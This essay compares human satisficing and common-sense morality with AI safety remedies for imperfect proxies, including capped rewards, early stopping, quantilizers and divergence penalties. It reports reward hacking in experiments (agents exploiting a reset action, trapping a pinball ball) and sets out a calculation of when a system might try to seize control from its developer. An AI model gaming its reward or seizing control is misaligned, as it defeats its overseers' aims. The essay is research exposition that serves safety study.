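Ben Bradley objected in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) that theories like Slote's permit people to make things worse for no reason. Suppose 100 people are about to be rescued and a bystander could push one back into the water. If saving 99 is good enough, the theory permits the push. A satisficer could answer that people may fall short of the best only when doing more would require a sacrifice from them. This rules out a pointless push, but it gives up the most distinctive part of Slote's view and returns to something close to Simon's.

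Scalar consequentialists, such as Alastair Norcross, avoid the problem by not dividing acts into right and wrong. They hold that saving 100 people is better than saving 99, which is far better than saving 1, and that there is no further fact about which of these is permitted. This view fits Ord's judgement about the three options, and it does not imply that the bystander may push anyone.

But the scalar view gives an optimiser no reason to stop. Someone who has saved 99 people still has a reason to save one more, and someone who counts only happiness will rank (4.25, 0) above every other state in the two-goods example. The view helps a conscientious person who is exhausted, because it makes doing less than the best easier to excuse, but it does not restrain a person who is keen to do the best by a faulty standard.

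Some effective altruists also argue against maximising by individuals who belong to a group. If all the members ask which job does the most good and reach the same answer, they crowd into one field. The group then has too few designers, writers and historians, even for work in that field. Defenders of maximising reply that this is maximising done badly, since a group that sought the most good overall would spread its members out. That is true of a well-coordinated group, but an individual usually can't see what everyone else is about to do. Satisficing doesn't solve this problem either, because people can also crowd into the first acceptable job.

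A stronger reply is that moderation can sacrifice a lot of good. If the best charity does ten times as much good per pound as a merely good one, a donor who settles for the good one gives up nine-tenths of what the money could have done, whereas saving 99 people out of 100 gives up only one-hundredth. The case also shows how Ord's aim differs from Simon's. The house seller can fix a price without knowing the best offer she could get, but a donor can't tell whether she is doing *most* of the good she can without some idea of the most she could do. She therefore avoids little searching by adopting Ord's aim, but it can allow her to refuse the last increment of good when achieving it would require, say, a lie.

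### Satisficing agents

A satisficing AI agent needs a proxy, a threshold, and some way of choosing among the options that reach the threshold. If U is the proxy and t the threshold, the agent may take any option a with U(a) ≥ t. The maximiser's favourite option always meets this condition if any option does. Setting a threshold therefore doesn't exclude the extreme options, and how safe the agent is depends on how it chooses among the acceptable ones. (Whether a satisficer would have reason to turn itself into a maximiser is a separate problem, which belongs with the question of whether restraints last.)

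In the two-goods example, suppose the agent must reach a happiness of at least 3.5. The table shows four ways to do it.

| How the agent meets the target | Happiness x | Beauty y | True value x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at 3.5 and lets beauty fall to zero | 3.50 | 0.00 | 3.50 |
| Maximises happiness | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |
| Starts at (3, 3) and raises only happiness, as far as needed | 3.50 | 3.00 | 6.50 |
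| Stops at 3.5 and spends all other resources on beauty | 3.50 | 3.12 | 6.62 |

All four agents have met the target, but the first has done worse than the maximiser. The target places no condition on beauty, so the true value can fall anywhere between 3.5 and 6.62. The third agent does well because it changes as little as possible and started with plenty of beauty. The same policy would end at a true value of only 4 if it started from (3, 0.5). Staying close to the starting point is what protects beauty here, and an agent could do that without any threshold.

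Raising the target also lowers the value of the best acceptable option. That option is worth only 6 if the agent must reach a happiness of 4, and about 4.90 if it must reach 4.2. A high enough target leaves a satisficer with almost the same choices as a maximiser.

Jobst Heitzig and his co-authors have developed a more elaborate agent with an *aspiration*, an expected total that it tries to hit rather than exceed. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system aspires to treat 60 patients in a week, and its first action leaves possible expected totals from 40 to 80. The aspiration is halfway up that range. If staff then fall ill and the range falls to 30 to 60, the system lowers its aspiration to the new midpoint, 45. If things go well and the range rises to 50 to 100, it raises its aspiration to 75. When the two cases are equally likely, the aspirations average 60, so the system meets its original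 target in expectation without still aiming for 60 after every setback.

Many sequences of actions usually lead to the same expected total. The designer can use this freedom to make the agent prefer, for example, actions that have small side effects or resemble familiar behaviour. Heitzig and his co-authors also allow aspirations about several quantities at once. In the two-goods example, an aspiration of exactly 3.5 for happiness would rule out pushing it to 4.25, but would still allow beauty to fall to zero. To prevent that, the designer would need an aspiration for beauty too, or one of the other safeguards.

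### Rewards with a ceiling

Another way to make an agent settle for enough is to cap its reward. An agent that gains nothing from happiness above 3.5 has no direct reason to raise happiness to 4.25. But a cap alone may not make the agent stop. Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI told to make a fixed number of paperclips can never be certain that it has made them. If it maximises its expected reward, it may keep checking, or make spares, for a tiny gain in confidence. A satisficer that accepts a 99 per cent chance of success can stop once it reaches that level.

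*Homeostatic* rewards cap the reward for meeting a need that returns, as when an animal eats until it is full and later gets hungry again. Designers hope that an AI system with these rewards will have less incentive to take extreme actions, because it gains nothing more once its needs are met. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether the cap prevents an agent from exploiting such a reward.

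The agent in the experiment had three needs: to explore (h₁), to pick things up (h₂) and to open doors (h₃). Each need started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grew steadily until an event relieved it. The total drive was D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃², and the reward at each step was the reduction in D. Over an episode, these reductions added up to the starting drive minus the final drive. Since the drive started at 0.75 and couldn't fall below zero, the agent could never earn more than 0.75 per episode from these reductions.

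The agent also earned a separate reward for finishing a task. In the main task, it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps on a small grid. In some runs, Metoyer gave it an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. He trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and counted the training runs in which the agent learned the task.

| Task | Learned without the reset | Learned with the reset |
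|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 71 of 80 runs | 2 of 80 runs |
| Key, locked door and ball | 20 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 runs |

The agents weren't following the best strategy for their reward. An agent that failed the task could earn at most 0.75. On each of the 200 layouts of the main task that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by using the reset once or twice and finishing the task. The trained agents earned about 0.7, nearly all of it from relief, and behaved almost at random. His untested explanation is that an almost random agent presses the reset often enough to collect most of the available relief, but reaches the goal too rarely to learn much from that reward.

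In one of the settings, training on the task reward alone succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Adding homeostatic rewards raised this to 20 of 20 without a reset, but lowered it to 1 of 20 with the reset. Metoyer then penalized the agent for each reset. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 runs learned the task, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did.

The experiment covers two simple tasks and one learning algorithm, so it can't show how often capped rewards would fail in larger systems. It does refute the idea that a cap makes a reward safe from exploitation. Caps are meant to prevent extreme effects on the world, and these agents caused none, but they didn't do the job. This failure is much less dangerous than a maximiser's, though it would deter any developer from using the design.

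Even without the reset, some agents in the main task learned to pick up and drop the key repeatedly. None of 20 agents did this when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 18 of 20 did when needs grew by 1/30, so a need that grows back quickly can keep an agent as busy as a need with no limit. Repeating the cycle earned less reward than finishing the task, because it relieved one need while the other two stayed high.

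### Targets out of reach

A satisficer can also fail to stop because nothing is good enough. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied this with a *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options that pay out with unknown probabilities. Their agent gives each option the value

share of past trials × (average reward so far − target)

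and picks the option with the highest value. If an option beats the target, having tried it often counts in its favour, so the agent stays with it. If every option falls short, having tried one often counts against it, so the agent turns to the ones it has neglected.

Suppose one option yields a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. With a target of 0.7, the agent settles on the first. With a target of 1, both options fall short, by 0.1 and 0.5. The agent then keeps switching so that each option's share of trials times its shortfall stays about equal, giving five-sixths of its trials to the better option and one-sixth to the worse. For as long as it runs, it averages about 0.07 less reward per trial than if it always chose the better option.

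Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight options each. With a target of 1, total loss grew linearly. The agent lost much less when it could lower its target based on what it had observed. They measured loss with the same reward that the agent pursues, so the study shows the effect of a bad target when the proxy is sound, not the harm to anything the proxy omits. It also shows how a satisficer with an impossible target keeps searching. In the two-goods example, any target for happiness above 4.25 is impossible.

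Lowering a target that is too high restores the restraint. Simon's model also lets the target rise when good options are easy to find, which would be risky to copy in an AI system. A person's target stops rising when the search gets difficult, but a very capable system might find each new target easy to reach and keep raising it towards the maximum.

### Satisfying what an AI system wants

The remedies so far limit how hard a system pursues the developer's objective. In 2026, some safety researchers proposed that developers also *satiate* unintended preferences that a system picked up in training, if these take few resources to satisfy. For example, a system might want a high score from whatever grades its work. The developer would give it nearly the full score for every task as long as nobody catches it undermining human control, with a small bonus for good work. The idea is modeled on hunger.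 Good people get hungry too, and people who have enough to eat rarely steal food.

Suppose experiments show that a system won't exchange a certain reward of 1 for any gamble with more than a 1 per cent chance of getting nothing. If the system wants only this reward, it would try to seize control only if its chance of success were above 0.99 times its credence that the developer will keep providing it. With a credence of 0.9, it would need a chance of about 89 per cent. A system with a much lower credence might try with a much lower chance of success.

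The calculation depends on the system having no larger ambitions. If a system also wants power, satisfying its easily satisfied preferences may leave the desire for power as the main influence on what it does. The system also has to believe the developer's promise and reveal what it wants. In one trial of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having preferences of its own. A satiated system may also put in less effort, as satisfied people sometimes do. The arrangement would stop working once a system was almost certain that it could take control.

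Satiation can reduce conflict between what the system wants and what its developer wants, but it doesn't improve the objective the developer gave it. A satiated system that faithfully pursues happiness alone will still neglect beauty. Satiation is therefore better suited to reducing the motive to cheat than to repairing an incomplete proxy.

### Stopping before the turn

An optimiser that stops early pursues the proxy only for as long as this seems to help, so it doesn't need a fixed target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop if the designer knows roughly how far the proxy differs from the true reward.

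They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. The total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of possible behaviours. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree. At 0°, the two rewards rank all behaviour the same way. Below 90°, pursuing the proxy almost always increases the true reward at first.

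Training moves the agent in a straight line, in the direction that increases the proxy fastest, until it reaches the boundary of what is possible. The agent then has to follow the boundary, and each bend turns it further from that direction. The true reward may begin to fall at one of these bends.

Let θ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward, and let φ be the angle between the agent's next step and the proxy. If φ + θ is more than 90°, or equivalently if cos φ is less than sin θ, the step would lower at least one of the reward functions that might be the true one. The designer can measure cos φ by dividing the proxy reward gained from the step by what a step of the same length straight towards the proxy would gain. The agent should stop once this ratio drops below sin θ, which is one half when θ is 30°.

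The same geometry applies to the two-goods example. The proxy x and the true value x + y are 45° apart, and sin 45° is about 0.71. From (3, 3), the agent raises happiness at the full rate until the resources run out at (3.58, 3). Its next step along the edge would raise happiness at only 0.55 of the full rate, which is below 0.71, so it stops there, at the highest true value on its route. The table shows what happens if the designer thinks the proxy is more accurate than it is.

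| Largest angle the designer allows for | Happiness x | Beauty y | True value x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° (correct) | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 20° | 3.87 | 2.42 | 6.29 |
| 10° | 4.09 | 1.58 | 5.67 |
| 0° | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in simulated environments, such as small grids and randomly generated decision problems. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early reduced the reward by between 10 and 44 per cent on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops the agent as soon as one possible true reward would fall, even if most of the others would go on rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding the fall is essential. They also warn that if the designer's angle is too small, the result can be as bad as with unrestricted optimisation.

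Neth proposes a rule called "chill optimization", which doesn't require knowing the angle. The optimiser builds the best proxy it can and pursues it until the true value starts to fall. It then stops, looks for a better proxy, and begins again. Someone has to know whether the true value is rising or falling, but they don't have to know by how much or measure every feature that matters. The rule doesn't guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, since the true value may fall from the first step.

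Delay is a serious weakness. In the earlier table that starts at (3, 3), the true value peaks at 6.58. Someone who notices the fall one row late stops at (4, 2), where the value is 6, the same as at the start. Someone who notices two rows late ends with 5.61, which is worse than the start. Neth adds that the true value can fall for reasons unrelated to the optimiser. A government that sees welfare decline during a drought might abandon a good policy, and it might fail to notice a harmful one during a boom. Stopping an AI system may also require it to let people switch it off.

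*Take Goodhart Seriously* disputes that designers of general-purpose AI can know where to stop. Nobody can write down the true value, so designers can't measure the proxy's largest errors. A widely used system also changes the world it operates in, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like, so the right stopping point may move during training.

The paper concludes that developers should set a limit in advance, either by ending training early to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the model can learn. This is sensible if evidence of harm would come too late. But developers who don't know where the turning point is can't know how large a margin to leave, and the paper gives no way to calculate it. They could stop far too soon or a little too late without knowing which.

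### Comparing the human and AI versions

Simon's satisficing saves effort, as the example of the shopper and her coat showed, so it is not a true counterpart to the AI version. Ord's moderation is a much closer match for early stopping, because both address the problem that the last gains on a proxy can bring the largest losses in things the proxy leaves out, whether a person or a machine is optimising.

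Both remedies assume that someone can judge roughly when to stop. Ord's runner can usually do so in time, and the designer of a narrow AI system may be able to as well, by asking experts to check the system's work during training. But centuries of human moderation provide little evidence that anyone would stop in time with a general-purpose system whose worst effects could be hidden or irreversible.

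The amount given up also differs. Someone who saves 99 people instead of 100 gives up 1 per cent of the good she could have done. In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, guaranteeing against overshooting meant giving up at least 10 per cent of the reward on average, and a donor choosing among very unequal charities could lose even more by settling early. Moderation sacrifices little only when the best option is not much better than a good one. Ord's case is constructed to meet this condition, but an AI developer would have to establish it for each task.

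## Staying close to accepted conduct: common-sense morality and quantilization

An optimiser that can't tell when to stop may still recognise which actions are normal. Most people would see that a plan that depends on lying to investors looks wrong, even if they couldn't say exactly what harm it would do. In common-sense morality, this sense of what is normal restrains people. A quantilizer restrains an AI system in a similar way, and under certain assumptions its designers can calculate a limit on the harm it does.

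### Common-sense morality as a decision procedure

People new to utilitarianism often take it to mean that they should calculate how much happiness each option would produce and pick the option with the most. Philosophers call this *naive utilitarianism*. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that naive utilitarians confuse a *criterion of rightness*, the standard that makes an act right, with a *decision procedure*, the method for deciding what to do. Happiness could be the correct standard even if constantly calculating it were a bad method. For example, someone who asks every morning which cereal would make her happiest will probably enjoy breakfast less than someone who just eats it.

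Calculating consequences also leaves room for bias. Ord imagines a person who decides that a friend's belongings would produce more happiness if he had them himself, and so takes something. The mistake is hard for him to notice because it favours him. A person who follows a rule against stealing avoids this mistake because he never does the calculation.

Some rules protect things that no single act destroys. One person who tips a little rubbish into a river barely changes the water, so someone who weighs each act separately will often conclude that it is permissible. If everyone in the town reasons this way, the town loses its water supply. Lies can erode trust in the same way, even though one lie may do no measurable damage.

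In his 2023 address, Ord said common-sense morality was his best guess at the procedure that leads to good outcomes, even by utilitarian standards. People have lived by its rules for thousands of years, while a clever new idea has no such record. Societies can keep a rule for its good effects without understanding them, so a rule may deserve to survive even if the reasons people give for it are wrong.

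A rule's survival is imperfect evidence in its favor, though, because a rule can also last by suiting the powerful or by helping one group dominate another. For much of recorded history, accepted conduct included slavery and the subjection of women. Ord grants this, and credits utilitarians with opposing several accepted wrongs long before most people did. He told 80,000 Hours that theories far from common sense have more "reformative power", because they are less likely to contain the prejudices of their time. But they also carry a greater risk of recommending something terrible.

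He therefore allows a few departures from common sense, after careful examination. He advises would-be reformers to discuss their ideas with friends and colleagues, listen to critics, and remember that most new moral ideas are wrong. He has departed from common sense twice himself. He came to believe that living morally includes donating to the charities that do the most good for the money, and that existential risk, the risk of permanently losing humanity's future, is one of the central problems people now face.

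Both of Ord's reforms add a duty and leave the old prohibitions in place. If he is wrong about charity, some donors will have done less good with their money than they hoped. Removing a prohibition, for example by permitting deception when the stakes are high, could do far more damage if it were a mistake. But some necessary reforms require people to break accepted rules. Those who helped slaves to escape broke the law, and waiting until their neighbours agreed would have left people enslaved. When caution does harm, it mainly harms people whom accepted conduct already treats badly.

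Ord suspects that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a naive utilitarian who had heard the philosophers' warnings and dismissed them. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023, but the verdict doesn't settle what he believed about ethics. Whatever his motives, following a firm rule against using customers' deposits would have stopped him, and it wouldn't have required a correct theory of value or a good forecast of cryptocurrency prices.

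Such rules matter more as a person's power grows. In a rough model that Ord described to 80,000 Hours, character multiplies the impact of everything else someone does, usually by a number between −1 and +1. This range is tiny compared with the differences in impact between charities, but a negative multiplier makes a person's impact harmful. Someone with a negative multiplier would do about a thousand times more damage with a billion-dollar company than with a million-dollar one.

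One reader of Ord's address worried that Ord would be too quick to make ironclad rules. In the reader's experience, some people treat a rule against lying as sacred while others treat it as a very reliable guide, and the second group can be just as trustworthy. But people are most likely to set a guide aside when the argument for an exception seems strongest, and bias or an incomplete theory may have produced that argument. An unbreakable rule, however, will sometimes be wrong in a real emergency. A middle course is to permit unusual acts but limit how often they occur.

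### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer takes this middle course. Its designer supplies a base distribution D, a proxy, and a fraction q. Suppose an AI system must choose a hospital's staff rota. D is the record of rotas that managers of similar hospitals have used, the proxy scores each rota by how much it shortens the queue, and q is 0.1.

| Rota | How often managers use it | Proxy score | How often the quantilizer uses it |
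|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 0% |
| B | 30% | 2 | 0% |
| C | 12% | 3 | 20% |
| D | 6% | 4 | 60% |
| E | 2% | 5 | 20% |

The system starts with the highest-scoring rota and works down until it has collected a tenth of all ordinary choices. This tenth contains the full 2 per cent for rota E, the full 6 per cent for rota D, and 2 of the 12 percentage points for rota C. The system then draws at random from this tenth, so it has a 20 per cent chance of choosing rota E, a 60 per cent chance of choosing rota D, and a 20 per cent chance of choosing rota C.

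Suppose rota E shortens the queue by making exhausted nurses work double shifts. A maximiser would use it every time, while the quantilizer would use it one time in five, which is still ten times as often as human managers do. The quantilizer would never use a rota that no manager had tried, however well it scored, because such a rota's base frequency is zero.

The random draw protects the hospital because nobody knows which of the high-scoring rotas are harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the central property formally. If D(a) is how often the base distribution takes action a, and Q(a) is how often the quantilizer takes it, then

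Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that the proxy leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden harm, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden harm of ordinary conduct. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer does at most ten times as much hidden harm on average as the people whose actions it samples. The designer doesn't have to know how much harm any particular action does, only that ordinary conduct does little harm on average.

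MIRI adds that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm can do better. If no action may become more than ten times as common as before, the highest expected score comes from making the best-scoring actions ten times as common until their probabilities add up to 1, which is the same as drawing from the top tenth.

In MIRI's example, an AI system told to cure cancer might reduce cancer rates by giving people another fatal illness. Medical researchers almost never do this, so a quantilizer with a base of ordinary medical research would be unlikely to do it either.

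### When choices repeat

The bound limits harm to a multiple of the ordinary harm, and that multiple can be large. Suppose ordinary conduct leads to ruin once in 10,000 choices. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's risk of ruin is at most one in 1,000 per choice. Over 1,000 independent choices, the total risk from ordinary conduct is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. The quantilizer's total risk could be as high as 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, if all the ruinous actions score in the top tenth. In that case, its risk would reach about 9.5 per cent after 100 choices.

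A series of actions can also be very unusual even when each action is ordinary. Suppose a trader sells a large block of shares on one day in ten. If selling always scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 sells every day. If the trader's daily decisions were independent, the trader would sell ten days running in only one of every ten billion ten-day periods, but the quantilizer does it every time. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

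The designer could apply the method to whole plans instead of single actions. The ten-day sale would then be at most ten times as likely as before, or one in a billion. But the designer would need a record of whole plans and their frequencies, which is much harder to collect. The system would also gain less on its proxy, because it would choose from the top tenth once instead of ten times.

Best-of-n sampling from a language model has a similar limit. An answer can win only if it appears among the n samples, so its chance of selection is at most n times its chance of appearing in one sample. With n = 10, this is the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The bound loosens as n grows, which allows the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured.

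### How much depends on the base

The two-goods example shows how much of the benefit comes from the base distribution. Suppose the base distribution assigns equal probability to every feasible combination of happiness and beauty. The table shows the average true value when a quantilizer ranks these combinations by happiness alone.

| Fraction q | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 1 (copies the base) | 3.81 |
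| 0.5 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 5.03 |
| 0.01 | 4.73 |
| Close to 0 (maximises) | 4.25 |

The quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages about 3.8 units of happiness and 1.2 of beauty. It does better than both the maximiser and the base, which includes many combinations that waste most of the resources.

Now suppose that people ordinarily keep both goods between 2.7 and 3.3, with each combination in that range equally likely. All of these combinations are feasible, and their average true value is 6.00. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws from those with happiness above 3.24. Beauty still averages 3, so the true value averages 6.27. Copying ordinary conduct already yields a higher average true value than any result in the table, and ranking by happiness adds only 0.27.

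A bad base does comparable damage. If people keep happiness between 2.7 and 3.3 but let beauty range only from 0 to 0.6, the base averages 3.30 and the quantilizer 3.57, both below the happiness maximiser's 4.25. This illustrates the objection about slavery, because a quantilizer that draws on a society with a serious blind spot will largely reproduce that blind spot. A quantilizer also has no procedure for reforming its base, whereas Ord's reformer can argue with her neighbours and change her mind.

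### Carey's experiments

Carey tested the method in three simulated tasks in which a proxy reward differed from the result he wanted. The quantilizers learned by imitating the demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy. He compared them with agents that imitated all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning agents that maximised the proxy.

| Task | True aim | Proxy | What the maximiser did |
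|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finish quickly | Position to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Stay up and move forward | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score without trapping the ball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

In all three tasks, the maximisers earned high proxy rewards but low true rewards, and the quantilizers did better. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger values of q gained little. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

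The result in Video Pinball is surprising because it was the only task for which the theory guaranteed anything. Carey points out that his agents only approximated quantilizers, since they learned from a sample of demonstrations. The approximation is harder for small fractions, which leave fewer demonstrations to learn from. The top hundredth contains about 38 of the 3,835 demonstrations for Hopper, but fewer than four of the 380 for Video Pinball.

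These 2019 experiments used small agents on short tasks. They support the claim that a quantilizer is safer than a maximiser when the proxy is bad, but give much weaker support to the claim that it is more useful than a good imitator. A developer would need the second claim to justify the extra work of ranking options.

### Penalties for moving away from a reference policy

A more common way to keep an AI system near trusted behaviour is to subtract a penalty from its reward. The penalty grows as the system's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions in each situation, moves away from a *reference policy*, which plays the same role as the base distribution. When developers train a language model on a reward model, the reference policy is usually the language model before that training. The penalty is usually KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues used to measure optimisation pressure.

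In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) worked out when a penalty of this kind protects the true reward. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations the reference policy encounters. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as the cars drive as people do. An agent that maximises average speed has the cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the main road flows freely and the drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so it had almost no effect on the correlation.

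Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. If gains are measured from the reference policy, in standard deviations of each reward, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies. For each combination of situation and action, we divide its frequency under the new policy by its frequency under the reference policy. The divergence is the average of these ratios, weighted by frequency under the new policy, minus 1. It is zero when the two policies are identical.

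The formula also applies to a quantilizer that makes a single choice. With q = 0.1, everything the quantilizer does is ten times as common as before, so χ² is 9. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the top tenth averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The formula then guarantees a true gain of about 0.5 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.9, but it does not guarantee any gain at 0.8, which many people would consider a good correlation. The actual result could be much better, because the formula assumes the worst relation between the two rewards that fits the correlation.

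Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to rare behaviour than KL divergence is. If a system always takes an action that the reference policy took once in a million choices, the KL divergence is about 14 and the chi-squared divergence is about a million. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is still about 1,000. If both penalties had the same weight, a proxy that overrates the action by 50 points could outweigh the KL penalty but not the square-root penalty.

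They also compare penalties on actions with penalties on the situations that a system reaches. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. If a system gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, its actions change little, but the patient's blood glucose can end up far outside the healthy range. This is the same problem as the trader's ten ordinary sales. A penalty on situations detects it because the patient's glucose readings differ greatly from the usual ones.

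The table shows the median true reward over five training runs for four of their tasks. Higher numbers are better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions only | KL, situations and actions | Chi-squared, situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
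| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every penalty in the table avoided the collapse that occurred without a penalty. Penalties that took situations into account did better than those on actions alone. The advantage of chi-squared over KL was less consistent. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on situations alone gave the best result, −10.24.

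In a fifth task, they trained a chatbot on a small reward model and judged it with a larger one. The reference policy scored 16.37. Training lowered the score to 9.16 without a penalty, but raised it to 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. The difference between the last two scores is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so it may be noise. Penalising actions is equivalent to penalising situations for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but not for agents that use tools over many steps, so the other four tasks are a better guide to such agents.

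Laidlaw and colleagues report each method's results at its best penalty strength. A developer who can't measure the true reward has no direct way to find that strength, so results in practice are likely to be worse. The chi-squared penalty on situations did well over a wider range of strengths than the penalties on actions, so a poor guess at the strength does less harm.

These findings are consistent with those of Gao and colleagues, who saw no measurable benefit from a KL penalty at a given divergence, because a penalty can still help by keeping the divergence small. It then works much like early stopping, with the same risk that the developer sets the limit in the wrong place.

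### Objections to quantilizers

One critic argued that a quantilizer is in effect a maximiser that can output only a short message. Suppose the base distribution picks plans by generating random computer programs. A plan that takes n bits to describe then comes up about once in 2ⁿ draws, so a quantilizer that draws from the top 2⁻ⁿ of plans will do about as well as the best n-bit plan. Conversely, a list of 2ⁿ random plans probably includes one from the top 2⁻ⁿ, and a maximiser can identify that plan by its place in the list, which takes about n bits. So a quantilizer that draws from the top fraction q of plans scores about as well as a maximiser that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. The critic concluded that anyone who distrusts a powerful AI system with a limited output should distrust a quantilizer equally.

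The argument shows that the two get similar proxy scores from a base of random programs, but not that they do similar harm. A short program that launches something dangerous may be fairly common among random programs but very rare in a record of human conduct, and the quantilizer's bound depends on how rare it is. The objection is stronger when q is tiny. A q of 0.1 corresponds to about 3.3 bits, while a q of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits and allows a million times the ordinary harm.

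A more serious problem is that the bound assumes hidden effects are never good. Suppose nine in ten ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1, and the tenth has a hidden harm of 9. The average hidden effect of ordinary conduct is then zero, so it looks harmless. But if the harmful actions have the highest proxy scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks only harmful actions and does 9 units of harm each time.

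Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee. If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximising, and quantilizing is worse than both. The case for quantilizers is therefore strongest in tasks where ordinary conduct has few hidden benefits and the proxy errs mainly by overrating bad options, as the Video Pinball task was built to be. Quantilizers suit open-ended research much less well, because a single ordinary decision could do enormous good or harm.

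MIRI describes a partial answer, in which the designer applies the limit only to a chosen domain so that the system can have a large effect elsewhere. This could work if someone knows which domain contains the dangerous effects, but it does not protect against harms outside that domain.

The designer must also choose q. If ordinary conduct causes an average hidden harm of k and has no hidden benefits, the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. Suppose that halving q always raises the average proxy score by 1. The q that maximizes this guaranteed minimum is then about 0.07 if k is 0.1, and about 0.007 if k is 0.01. An auditor can estimate k by closely examining a sample of ordinary actions, which is easier than writing down everything that matters. But an audit of 1,000 actions would probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10,000 actions, and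 such a disaster may account for most of k.

Developers may also be tempted to keep lowering q, because each reduction visibly raises the score while the added risk stays hidden until something goes wrong. This pressure would be strongest for a company whose competitors use a lower q.

Quantilizers don't avoid gambles as such. If ordinary people often take a certain gamble, a quantilizer may take it even more often than they do. Forethought considers its proposal for risk-averse AIs similar in spirit to quantilization, but different in, among other things, the type of risk aversion.

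### Asking an AI system to act conventionally

Anthropic gives its Claude models advice very close to the advice for people. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing how it wants the models to think and behave. In it, the company asks Claude to keep a very strong default towards conventional, expected behaviour and to respect basic norms that most people share, such as those against lying and exploitation.

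Anthropic allows Claude to reach unusual conclusions about ethics, but asks it to be more cautious about acting on them. If an argument leads Claude towards an act that seriously conflicts with widely shared norms, Claude should treat the conflict as strong evidence that the argument is wrong, however convincing each step seems. Anthropic thinks this check matters even more for a system as new and potentially powerful as Claude than for a person. Ord's reformer shows similar caution by discussing a new moral idea with critics before she acts on it.

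This approach relies on the model's own judgement of what is conventional, which comes largely from training on human writing, rather than on a base distribution and a fraction q. The model can apply that judgement to situations with no recorded precedent, where a quantilizer would have no trusted frequencies to draw on. But there is no mathematical bound on the damage if the model misjudges what people would accept or reasons its way around the default.

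### The pair under the three-part test

Common-sense morality and quantilization both protect against strange acts that score well on an incomplete value. Common-sense morality also protects people from their own self-serving calculations and preserves the trust they need from one another. A quantilizer wasn't designed for either of these further purposes, though it may inherit some honesty from the people whose conduct it copies.

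Both remedies assume that ordinary conduct does little harm, but the evidence for this comes from people and applies only partly to AI systems. Customs have been tested on people, who act slowly and one at a time. It is normal for an investor to sell shares after bad news, but if a million copies of one AI system all did so in the same second, they could start a crash. An AI developer would therefore need evidence that an action is safe at the scale and speed at which AI systems would perform it. Anthropic's default has the same problem, since there is not yet a settled convention for how AI systems should behave.

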